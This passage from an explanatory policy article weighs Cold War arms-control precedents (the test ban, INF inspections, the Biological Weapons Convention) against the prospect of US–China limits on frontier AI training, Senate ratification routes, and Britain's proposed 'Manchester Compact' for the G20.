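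The hotline is a good precedent for the incident channel. The test ban treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years. The test ban suggests that a first limit on AI would cover whatever each country can detect from outside the other's borders. They can detect less AI training than bomb testing this way, because fallout drifts across borders while a training run gives off little except heat.

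The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated 2,692 missiles, shows that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in the Soviet city of Votkinsk to check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But missiles are large and have no civilian use, and because the treaty banned a whole class of them, finding even one would prove a violation. AI chips, by contrast, are small, private companies own most of them, and the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work. The INF inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile.

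The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

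This is strong evidence against an AI limit that depends on trust. Frontier AI should be easier to police than biological weapons for now, because 100,000 chips are harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine plant. That advantage shrinks as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls.

Governments may also be reluctant to use the inspection rights they have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever used this power. China belongs to the convention and accepts its routine inspections, but opening its best AI data centers to Americans would be a much bigger concession than accepting visits to chemical plants.

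### The 67-vote hurdle

A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. If all 56 Democrats in the Senate from January 2027 voted for it, it would still need at least 11 Republicans. The Senate approved the 1963 test ban by 80 votes to 19 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but in 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests, with only 48 in favour. Ronald Reagan's support made it easier for Republicans to vote for the INF Treaty, so a Republican president may also have the best chance of getting an AI treaty approved.

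An agreement can take effect without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve it by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1972 for the first US–Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles. Such a law needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans instead of 11. A president can also make an executive agreement without any vote, as John F. Kennedy did for the hotline, and this would be enough for an incident channel. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, which is weaker than an executive agreement. The Senate never approved it, and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

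A president who avoids a treaty vote would probably still need Congress to limit AI development. A 1961 law bars the executive branch from agreeing to limit American "armaments" in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a further act of Congress, and it is unclear whether this covers AI. Even if it doesn't, no existing law clearly lets a president cap the size of American companies' training runs. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply to only one developer at a time. Foreign inspectors would also need legal access to private data centers. Congress could model this on the law it passed in 1998 to let international inspectors into American chemical plants.

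China's legislature would approve any treaty Xi Jinping wanted, so ratification there would not be the obstacle it is in the US Senate. It is less certain that he would want a treaty that let Americans into Chinese data centers, or that the US government would trust a country where a whistleblower might go to prison.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying a broader approach. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The group includes both the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

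- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The Compact would cover incident reporting and independent checks, but Burnham has not proposed a cap on training. The G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, so even a strong text would not bind anyone until national governments made it law. Trump is an obvious obstacle. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and in Shenzhen he rejected "globalist regulation".

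Timing is another difficulty, because the leaders will not meet to sign the Compact until November 2027 and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

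The Compact could still help Washington and Beijing without limiting either of them. If the G20 agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident and how quickly a company must report one, the two governments could use the same threshold for their own channel. Trump might find it easier to accept that definition in a deal with Xi than in a G20 declaration.
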